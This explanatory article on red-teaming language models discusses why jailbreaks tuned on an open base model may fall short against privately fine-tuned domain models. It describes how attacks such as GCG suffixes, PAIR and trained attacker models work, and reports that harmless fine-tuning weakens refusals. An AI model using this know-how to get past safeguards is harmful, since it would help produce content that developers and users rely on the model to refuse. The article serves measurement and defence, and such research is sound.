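# Why attacks tuned on general-purpose language models can fall short against models fine-tuned on domain data

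## What are an attacker model, a fine-tuned target and a transferred attack?

An attack on a language model is an input that a person or program writes to make the model do something its developer meant to prevent. In red teaming, developers and outside testers write such attacks to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Much of this work is done on general-purpose models that anyone can download or query, but the system that needs testing is often a different model, such as a general-purpose one that a hospital, law firm or bank has trained further on its own material.

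Suppose a bank downloads an open model such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trains it on customer-service records, and uses it as the chat assistant on its website. It keeps the new version private. A tester downloads the original, finds prompts that get past its refusals, and tries them on the bank's assistant. Only some of them work. The tester can't easily tell whether the others failed because the assistant is safer or because the prompts fitted the original better. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a strict version of this situation. The attacker knows the released model completely and knows that the target descends from it, but has never seen the private training data and cannot query the target.

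The downloaded original is the source model, on which the tester develops the attack. The bank's assistant is the target model. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns the original into the assistant, so the original is also the target's base model. (Tan and colleagues call the base model a "pretrained model", although it has already had safety training.) A transferred attack is one developed on a source model and then used on a different target. It may succeed and still do worse than the best attack the tester would have found with the same effort on the target itself. This shortfall is called the transfer loss.

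A jailbreak is a prompt from an adversarial user that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have made it refuse. A prompt injection diverts the model from the user's task through hostile instructions in something it reads along the way, such as an email or an uploaded invoice, so the user may be innocent. Some papers, including *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly.

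*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the jailbreaker's task as finding a prompt $P$ such that $\mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1$, where the response $R$ is a sample from $q_T(P)$, the target's distribution over responses. Success is specific to the target $T$, because changing $T$ changes the distribution of responses to the same $P$. The judge is usually another model, and it can be wrong. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 100 cases. The one they chose, Llama Guard, wrongly flagged 7 percent of the harmless cases and missed 47 percent of the real jailbreaks. Such errors affect the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

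### How attacks get made

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves a harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix of about twenty tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. The suffix is meant to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. If $x$ is the whole input and $y^*$ the agreeing opening, GCG searches for the suffix that minimises $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$. Because tokens are discrete, GCG can't adjust the suffix gradually. It uses the gradient of the loss to rank possible replacements at each position, tests a random batch of single-token swaps from the top of the ranking, keeps the best, and repeats. At common settings, this takes about 256,000 evaluations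 per request. Summing the loss over 25 requests gives a suffix for general use. One such suffix worked on 98 of 100 new requests to the open model Vicuna-7B, and another worked on 84 of 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The suffixes are mostly gibberish, and each token was chosen because it lowered a loss computed from one particular set of weights.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the method of Chao and colleagues, uses no gradients and relies instead on an attacker model, a language model that writes attack prompts. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model gets the prompt, the reply and the score back and tries again. A standard run consists of thirty such conversations of at most three rounds each, so it uses at most 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88 percent of 100 harmful requests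 to Vicuna-13B, with an average of ten queries per success. It succeeded on 48 percent with GPT-4, 4 percent with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2. The prompts are ordinary readable text built on role play, logical argument or appeals to authority. PAIR does not change the attacker model's weights, so anything the attacker model learns about the target is stored only in the conversation and is lost when the conversation ends.

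The choice of attacker model strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran PAIR and three similar methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Success fell steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A prompt-writing attack may therefore do badly on a new target because the target is more capable than the attacker, rather than because the attack transfers poorly.

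Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights. The attacker model writes prompts, the target answers, a scorer turns each answer into a reward, and training makes the rewarded kinds of prompt more likely. The result is an attack policy, a rule for choosing which attack prompt to produce in a given case. In *Active Attacks* (2025), the policy is the attacker model's own probability distribution over prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues trained an early attack policy against a chatbot of 280 billion parameters, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Questions from a model without this training drew offensive replies 3.7 percent of the time, while questions from the most aggressively trained attacker drew them over 40 percent of the time. But 78 percent of that attacker's questions contained the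 word "invisible". It had settled on one type of question that this chatbot handled badly, so most of the gain came from exploiting a weakness that there is no particular reason to expect in another model.

Current versions give the attacker model more information. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) provide a written goal, along with an example of that goal or a way to disguise the request. A judge scores the target's reply against a rubric for that goal. The attacker receives a small reward for a well-formed attack that fails and a much larger one for an attack that succeeds.

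A policy can also be separate from the model that writes the prompts. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) left the attacker model unchanged and trained a small network, with as few as 2,201 weights, to choose which harmful query and which known tactics to give it. Over 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, random choices succeeded 8.8 percent of the time and the network's choices up to 45.0 percent. Both used the same attacker model and the same tactics, so the difference came from learning which choices work against this target.

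### What the attacker can reach

The tester's access to the target determines which of these methods can run on it directly. A tester who has the weights (white-box access) can compute gradients and therefore use GCG. A tester who can only send queries (black-box access) lacks the gradients GCG needs, but can still use PAIR, as well as reinforcement learning if the service allows enough queries. Tan and colleagues add no-box access, where the attacker sees none of the target's replies while preparing the attack. The attacker must then use stock tricks or prepare the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker controls. In the bank's case, the surrogate could be the original Llama or a copy of it that the tester has fine-tuned. The same attack can therefore be white-box for the surrogate and no-box for the target, so the term "white-box" is clear only when the model is named.

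Gradient-based attacks such as GCG need a model's weights, but an attacker can use those of the base model, which are public. Tan and colleagues found that prompts optimised on the base model can still work on private models fine-tuned from it, which inherit part of its weakness. Purpura and colleagues, who work on AI at the bank Capital One, are therefore right that these attacks depend on knowing weights, but wrong to conclude that fine-tuning makes a model "immune to gradient-based attacks".

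### Kinds of fine-tuning

A target may have been through several fine-tuning procedures. In supervised fine-tuning, the bank collects inputs $x$ with the answers $y$ it wants, and adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more probable, minimising $-\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with far fewer trainable values. It freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, training only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 values, while full fine-tuning trains nearly 16.8 million. A small correction can still change behaviour a great deal. Panfilov and colleagues needed attacker models that would not refuse to generate attacks, so they used LoRA and about 1,500 harmful examples to remove refusals from 22 models.

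In continued pretraining, the model keeps predicting the next token, as in its original training. The training data is a large body of raw text, such as company filings, court judgments or medical papers, rather than question-and-answer pairs. Developers use this method to teach the model a field's vocabulary and facts, and often add supervised fine-tuning afterwards so that it follows instructions properly.

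Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or another model, mark which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict those marks, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation is a variant that doesn't use a separate reward model. Preference training and supervised fine-tuning can both teach a model to refuse if the developer includes refusals in the data, but a set of customer-service records may well contain none.

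### Three differences between source and target

When a prompt transferred from the original Llama fails on the bank's assistant, the cause may be the model's weights, the subject matter or the application, and these are easy to confuse. A tester who blames the weights will rerun the search on a closer copy of the target, which won't help if the problem is that the attacker model lacks banking knowledge.

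GCG picks a suffix's tokens using the source model's weights. Even light fine-tuning changes those weights, so a suffix that was close to optimal on the source may not be on the target. Tan and colleagues nearly isolated this effect by fine-tuning released models on general instruction, coding and mathematics data and taking the harmful requests from standard lists. The attacker therefore needed no new expertise and faced no new software. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) instead tests an attacker on entirely different models, taking a prompt-injection attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra and using it against six models that were not part of its training.

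Subject knowledge can be missing even when the weights are identical. At a bank, a damaging answer might be advice on disguising where a payment came from, or a confident misstatement of a loan's terms. An attacker model that knows little about banking may never produce a request that leads to such an answer, and the judge may not recognise the answer either. Purpura and colleagues warn that generic models can be poor judges in specialised settings such as finance. In this literature, "domain" does not always mean subject area. Padmakumar and colleagues use "out-of-domain" for a goal whose type of misbehaviour was absent from the attacker's training, whatever the subject.

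The bank also surrounds the model with standing instructions that the customer never sees, documents fetched to help with an answer, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a tool that looks up accounts. A filter can block a prompt that would succeed against the model alone, and a prompt injection may only be possible because the application reads documents. Some recent work therefore treats the whole application as the target. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), the attacker trains against a guarded application and is scored differently for each objective. For example, an attack on a detector of personal data is rewarded for what the detector misses. *GPT-Red* (2026), on an attacker trained by self-play, describes the ultimate test as reaching malicious goals against real systems with "incomplete knowledge of the system's underlying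 model and harness design", where the harness is the software that runs the model and its tools.

### Early history of transfer

Attacks that transfer between models predate chatbots, and the early results concern systems that have long since been replaced. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes to an image too slight to notice could make a classifier mislabel it, and that some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Transfer rates were uneven. Images of digits altered to fool one small network every time caused 6.6 percent errors on a somewhat larger one, though stronger random noise caused none. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked commercial services whose workings they could not see. With 800 queries they trained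 a substitute model, built adversarial images on it, and got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96.19 and 88.94 percent of them. Their definition of transfer required both models to perform the same task. In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied transfer to jailbreaks, tuning suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and testing them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted any success, they reached 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2. They suspected that the attacks transferred better to the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

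## When is a transferred attack sub-optimal, and how is the loss measured?

The loss from transfer is the difference between the transferred attack's success rate and the rate that an attack developed on the target itself would reach with the same effort. Zou and colleagues' suffixes reached 46.9 percent on GPT-4. If an attack developed on GPT-4 would have reached 50 percent, the loss was small, and if it would have reached 95 percent, the loss was large. Attackers usually can't measure this loss because they had no chance to develop an attack on the target.

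Let $\Pi$ be the set of attack policies that an attacker could arrive at with a given budget of queries or computing time. For a policy $\pi$ in that set, $J_S(\pi)$ is its success rate on the source and $J_T(\pi)$ its success rate on the target, over the same harmful requests and with the same judge. Let $\pi_S$ be the policy that does best on the source and $\pi_T$ the one that does best on the target. The transfer loss is

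$$L = J_T(\pi_T) - J_T(\pi_S).$$

$L$ is never negative, and a transferred attack is sub-optimal whenever $L$ is above zero, even if the attack often succeeds. $L$ is easily confused with the drop $J_S(\pi_S) - J_T(\pi_S)$, which compares the same attack's performance on the source and target models. If the target is harder to attack, this drop can be large even when the transferred attack is the best one available and $L$ is zero.

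### How large the loss can be

The loss depends on how differently the two models respond to the same policies. Let $\Delta$ be the largest such difference, the maximum of $|J_T(\pi) - J_S(\pi)|$ over all policies in $\Pi$. Adding and subtracting success rates on the source splits the loss into three brackets:

$$L = [J_T(\pi_T) - J_S(\pi_T)] + [J_S(\pi_T) - J_S(\pi_S)] + [J_S(\pi_S) - J_T(\pi_S)].$$

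The outer brackets are each at most $\Delta$, and the middle one is at most zero because no policy beats $\pi_S$ on the source. So $L \le 2\Delta$. The factor of 2 arises because a policy's success rate on the source can differ from its success rate on the target by up to $\Delta$ in either direction. It can be too low for the policy that would have been best on the target and too high for the policy the attacker picks.

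The argument comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound of this form for a classifier's expected error and calls the counterpart of $\Delta$ the discrepancy. The bound has a further term because a learner sees only a finite sample of the source data. Similarly, an attacker who tunes a suffix on 25 requests has only a rough estimate of $J_S$, and the policy that looks best on those requests may not be $\pi_S$.

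A small $\Delta$ guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when $\Delta$ is large. If fine-tuning lowered the success rate of every policy by 40 points, $\Delta$ would be 40 points and the loss zero, since the ranking of the policies would be unchanged. A single bad policy that behaves oddly on the target can also inflate $\Delta$. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes this criticism of the classifier bounds, which take a maximum over every possible classifier, including bad ones that no learner would choose. Computing $\Delta$ also requires success rates on the target, which a tester without access to the target doesn't have. The bound helps to explain where a loss can come from, but it is of little use for predicting the loss on a particular bank's assistant.

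### An invented example

Suppose a tester has only two ways of framing a harmful request. Framing A is generic role play, and framing B presents the request as routine work in a bank's compliance department. The bank has an early version of its assistant and a later one, both fine-tuned from the same source model. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Source model | Early assistant | Later assistant |
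|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A (generic) | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Framing B (banking) | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| Transfer loss from choosing A | – | 30 points | 15 points |

A tester who tunes on the source picks A. Against the early assistant, A succeeds 40 percent of the time and B would have succeeded 70 percent of the time, so the loss is 30 points. A's success rate drops only 20 points from source to target, so a tester who measured only A would underestimate the loss. The bound allows a loss of up to 80 points, twice B's 40-point rise.

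A succeeds more often against the later assistant than it did against the source, so the tester has little reason to look for B. Yet A's success rate is still 15 points below that of the best available attack. The bound here is 110 points, which is uninformative because a loss can't exceed 100 points. The bank should worry more about the later assistant even though the transfer loss is half as large, because 70 percent of attempts now work for an attacker who knows nothing about banking.

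### Success that needs no attack

A's higher success rate on the later assistant may have nothing to do with A. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so that it answers more harmful requests even without an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the source model answers 5 percent of plain harmful requests and the later assistant answers 40 percent. A's measured success then rises from 60 percent on the source to 70 percent on the assistant, although the part A adds falls from 55 points to 30.

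Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, make this correction by reporting the success rate with an adversarial suffix minus the rate without it, and setting negative results to zero. The subtraction doesn't identify which requests needed the attack. With 40 percent success on plain requests and 70 percent with A, the share that succeeds only with A could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, because A may also trigger refusals of requests that the assistant would otherwise have answered. The baseline matters when comparing source with target, but it drops out of the transfer loss itself, where both terms are success rates on the same target and the same amount comes off each. (Setting negative results to zero can break this.)

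The baseline also needs as many tries as the attack, because repetition alone can produce a high apparent success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is). They counted a request as successful if any of its 50 answers passed the judge, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 0.88 on the same model, with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful (one asks for tips on adult dating apps), so the 0.83 rate is a poor measure of danger.

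Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect with 50 requests that were more clearly harmful and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. None of the unmodified requests succeeded when the same Llama model answered each one once. When it answered each one 100 times, half succeeded, or about 42 percent according to an informal manual check. The paper recommends running the unmodified requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack.

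### What counts as a success

The cheapest judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts anything without one as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began by trying to reproduce a published success rate of 43 percent against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that merely translates the request into Scots Gaelic. The answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. StrongREJECT, the benchmark they built in response, has a judge model decide whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rate how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

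$$(1 - r) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no usable information, because an attacker needs a model that is both willing and able to help. A jailbreak can make a model more willing but less able. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. Dolphin doesn't refuse, so any fall in its scores meant its answers had got worse. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. This loss is smaller in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1 percent of benchmark performance for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

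Compared with human labels on 1,361 answers, refusal matching overstated success by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusal matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so an attacker who used it to choose a policy would have tended to choose a poor one. Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 with translation into little-used languages, which succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases by keyword matching but 2.7 percent by StrongREJECT's criteria. Of the 50 answers from Vicuna that they checked by hand, 31 only translated the request back into English.

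Refusal matching can overcount successful attacks on fine-tuned models. For example, a bank's assistant may have learned to turn away unwanted questions by pointing the customer to a help page. If its wording isn't on the list of refusal phrases, every such answer would count as a successful attack. Usefulness scores are also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning may change how much a model knows about the subject of the request. A higher score on the target can mean weaker refusals or better answers.

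Better judges still make mistakes, and these may be more frequent on one model than on another. If a fraction $\alpha$ of attempts truly succeed, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems on which half of all attempts truly succeed and the judge is 80 percent accurate. The measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge misses more successes on one system and flags more failures on the other. In a comparison of source and target, those 14 points would look like an effect of fine-tuning.

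The transfer loss is a little safer from judge error, because both attacks run on the same target. If the judge's error rates are the same for both attacks, they only shrink the loss by the factor TPR − FPR. In the example that factor is 0.6, so a true loss of 30 points would appear as 18. But error rates also vary with the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on answers from four models under five attack methods, and finds the judges close to chance. The HarmBench judge was right on 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and on 58 percent of Gemma-27B's. These figures understate how accurate judges would be in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. But flagged answers are the ones counted as successes. In one comparison, correcting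 for false alarms moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place.

### How many tries

Most papers count a request as successful if any of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, that is 1 percent for one attempt and about 60 percent for 90, the most that a standard PAIR run uses. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred can produce the same 60 percent with no real success. Repeated attempts also magnify small differences between models. If fine-tuning raises $p$ from 0.1 to 1 percent, a single-attempt test will barely show the change, but the success rate over 90 attempts will rise from about 9 to 60 percent.

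Chouldechova and colleagues trace one well-known comparison to this effect. An attack that varies only the target's sampling settings had scored 0.89 against 0.31 for GCG, but its score used the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG's used one. Nguyen and colleagues found that a ranking on Vicuna reversed when they limited each method to at most five answers. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request fell from 64 to 16 percent, while a fictional-scenario template rose from 32 to 66 percent. The rewriting method also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

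A fair measure of transfer loss gives both attackers the same development budget, each on its own model, and then the same number of scored attempts on the target, with requests that neither has used for tuning. It is easy to overstate the loss by running PAIR on the target with up to 90 queries, counting any success, and comparing the result with one attempt per request using a prompt from the source. Part of the gap then comes from PAIR having up to 89 more attempts.

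Scoring a single answer has drawbacks too. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that judging one answer, built from the most probable token at each step, makes models look more robust than they are and can change which model ranks as safer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, take ten answers to each prompt and report the mean score, which they call strength, and the maximum, which they call success. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Either measure could serve as $J$, but the best policy can depend on which is used, and the maximum is more sensitive to temperature. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, single-answer success stayed at about 0.2 across all but the highest temperatures,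 while success over 49 answers rose. A bank that runs its assistant at a different temperature from the tester's copy of the source model can therefore shift the maximum without any change to the weights.

The precision of the measured loss also depends on the number of requests. Assuming the two measurements are independent, a 95 percent interval around the invented 15-point loss would run from about −1 to 31 points with 50 requests, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and from about 9 to 21 points with StrongREJECT's 313.

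### The best attack as a yardstick

Researchers cannot measure $J_T(\pi_T)$ directly, so in practice they use the success rate of the strongest attack tried on the target. If that attack is weak, the transfer loss looks small or even negative. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral-7B in nine configurations, combining its three styles of persuasion with one, two or three rounds of conversation. The average configuration succeeded on 39.7 percent of 100 prompts and the best on 69 percent. At least one of the nine succeeded on 88 percent. A transferred attack with a 60 percent success rate would therefore beat PAIR's average by 20 points, but fall 9 points short of its best configuration and 28 short of all nine together. The last comparison is unfair unless the transferred attack also gets nine tries. The 69 percent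 may also be slightly too high, because the best configuration was chosen on the same prompts used to score it, which favours lucky configurations.

Even the instructions to the attacker model need to stay fixed, because a tester who rewrites them before moving from the source model to the bank's assistant changes the attack as well as the target. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker model and the method constant and varied only the instructions, over 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that included examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm explicitly were associated with lower ones.

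Published transfer rates often don't measure $J_T$. Tan and colleagues define the transfer success rate as the number of prompts that succeed on both models divided by the number of all prompts, so failures on the source also lower it. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts succeed on the source, and 40 of those also succeed on the target, along with 20 that failed on the source. The transfer success rate is 40 percent, although 80 percent of the prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target, and the attack success rate on the target is 60 percent. Calculating the transfer loss from that 60 percent still requires developing an attack on the target itself.

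## What does fine-tuning on domain data change in the target's safeguards?

The bank's assistant may answer more harmful requests than the original Llama, even if the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful. Nearly all the answers in customer-service records are helpful, so they give the model little training in refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning can therefore alter the weights that produce refusals, and the bank won't notice if it only checks how well the assistant handles banking questions.

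Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both now long out of date. They trained each model for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with helpful answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests without any jailbreak. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share rated 5 rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Training on Dolly, another general instruction set, weakened the safeguards somewhat less.

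Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to the safeguards. More passes through the data did not always increase the damage, perhaps because an overfitted model also gives poorer harmful answers. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 brought no further improvement. In every test, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. A bank would care most about fraud and economic harm, and an average over all categories would understate the damage in those two.

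### What changes inside the model and what survives

Researchers still disagree about why harmless data have this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations. Safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, depend on a small share of the weights, or wear off quickly because pretraining used so much more data. Others concern the fine-tuning data, such as how closely they resemble the safety training data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that training a model to answer harmless questions it would at first refuse can teach it to answer harmful ones too. A bank's records might well include harmless questions like these, for example from staff who need to recognise money laundering.

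Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. The model's attack success rate on Qi and colleagues' benchmark, again with plain requests, rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. To test whether a few unusual examples were responsible, Guo and colleagues instead selected the 100 examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training data. This made the increase smaller, but the rate still reached 52.7 percent.

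To see what had changed, researchers took a version of the model with extra safety training, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and translated the activations at each layer into the words they favoured. The signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words now grew larger. The activations still carried information that should have led to a refusal, but it no longer decided the answer. Copying in the final layer's activations from the model before fine-tuning restored 96.9 percent of the lost margin in favour of refusal. This result does little to locate the damage, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would have restored most of the margin wherever the damage lay.

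The ease of repair is more persuasive evidence that the model can still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, and after training on 5,000 examples, 50 were enough. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful. In the version with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without further training. (GCG does the reverse when it pushes a model to begin by agreeing.) If the internal signal behind refusals, which some researchers call a refusal direction, survives fine-tuning, that may also help explain why some attack prompts that work on the base model still work on the fine-tuned one.

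However, the training that produced the 75.4 percent figure also damaged the model's general performance. The same 100 examples lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A bank would be unlikely to deploy such a model for customers.

### A test with engineering, legal and cybersecurity data

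Alpaca covers general instructions, so these results don't show what domain data do. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) compared general and domain data in *Accidental Vulnerability*. They used LoRA to fine-tune six versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one on Alpaca, three on small sets of questions and answers about electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two on deliberately harmful data.

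They then ran GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, three attacks that use gradients to search for effective prompts, on the original and each new version. Each attack had five attempts per request, and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged the answers. Separately, they sent every version 400 harmful requests with no attack.

| Training data | Examples | Average success of three attacks | Successes out of 240 | Success of 400 plain requests |
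|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8% | 45 | 17.0% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 20.4% | 49 | 17.5% |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 48 | 17.0% |
| Legal | 500 | 21.7% | 52 | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 52 | 17.75% |
| First harmful set | 4,948 | 42.5% | 102 | 57.0% |
| Second harmful set | 4,994 | 61.7% | 148 | 62.25% |

Pandey and colleagues ran three attacks on 80 test prompts (12 on drugs and chemicals, 21 on copyright, 16 on cybercrime, 17 on manipulation and 14 on other crime), which gives 240 results. A single success moves an attack's score by 1.25 points. Engineering data added three successes, and legal and cybersecurity data added seven each. Seven extra successes are a rise of 2.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −4 to 10 points if the 240 results were independent. They are not quite independent, since each prompt appears three times. Even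 so, the study can't show that domain data made the model more vulnerable, although Pandey and colleagues write in the abstract that domain-specific fine-tuning can do this. The effect of the harmful data is far too large to be chance.

Most of the extra successes with legal data weren't especially dangerous either, since five of the seven came from the copyright category, where most prompts are requests for song lyrics or passages from books. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity data added four successes on copyright and four on cybercrime, and removed one on chemicals.

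Results for plain requests were similar. Out of 400, the cybersecurity version answered three more than the original, the legal version two more and the engineering version the same number. The three attacks were also weak. GCG succeeded on 13.8 percent of its prompts against the original model, below the 17.0 percent for plain requests, though the two sets of requests differ. A stronger attack, which adjusts the model's internal numerical representation of a prompt instead of the prompt's words, succeeded 62.5 percent of the time before fine-tuning. After 500 training steps, it succeeded 70.0 percent of the time on the cybersecurity version, 60.0 percent on the engineering version and 57.5 percent on the legal version. With 80 prompts, these differences could also be noise.

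The small effects may be due more to the training than to the subject matter. Pandey and colleagues stopped training when the loss reached 1.3, to keep all versions comparable, and the domain sets contained at most 1,131 examples. The domain versions scored almost exactly the same as the original on four general benchmarks. A bank that trained longer on more data could see a larger change.

Pandey and colleagues also looked for properties of the training data that predict vulnerability. They report, for example, a correlation of 0.708 between attack success and the toxicity of the training prompts. But two of their six datasets are deliberately harmful, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data. Their significance levels correspond to 18 data points, which suggests that they counted each dataset three times, once per attack.

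Pandey and colleagues ran the attacks afresh on each fine-tuned model, so their study measures vulnerability, not transfer. For instance, GCG attacked the legal version using gradients computed on that same version. In the notation used earlier, the results estimate $J_T$ for attacks developed on the target. To find the transfer loss, they would also have had to take the prompts they found on the original model and try them on the other six.

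### Larger adaptations to medicine, finance and law

Cisco, a security vendor that sells a service for testing AI models, reports a much larger effect. It compared Llama-2-7B with three variants that Microsoft researchers had adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. The researchers had trained each variant further on text from its field, turned into reading-comprehension exercises and mixed with general instructions. Cisco sent each model 250 queries from an existing collection of jailbreaks and rated the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 4. For the original model, 1.6 percent of answers scored above 1, compared with 26.4 to 27.6 percent for the variants.

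Cisco describes the fine-tuned variants as having "over 22 times" the original's odds of giving a harmful response. That figure is correct for odds, but the rates differ about 17-fold, or roughly 67 harmful answers against 4. The variants scored slightly lower than the original on a separate rating of whether they understood the query, so better comprehension doesn't explain the rise.

The three variants' rates lie within 1.2 points of each other. Medicine, finance and law would probably have produced more varied results if the subject mattered much, so the shared training method is the more likely cause. The general instructions in the mix might be enough to explain the damage, as Alpaca was in Qi and colleagues' tests, but Cisco had no comparison model trained on general instructions alone. Cisco also didn't establish which version of Llama each variant was built on, and a version without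 safety training would have had no refusals for fine-tuning to weaken.

Nobody had tuned Cisco's jailbreaks on the variants, so the test shows that an attacker can do much better against a domain model than against the original without adapting the attack. The test does not measure transfer loss, because Cisco did not develop an attack on the variants for comparison.

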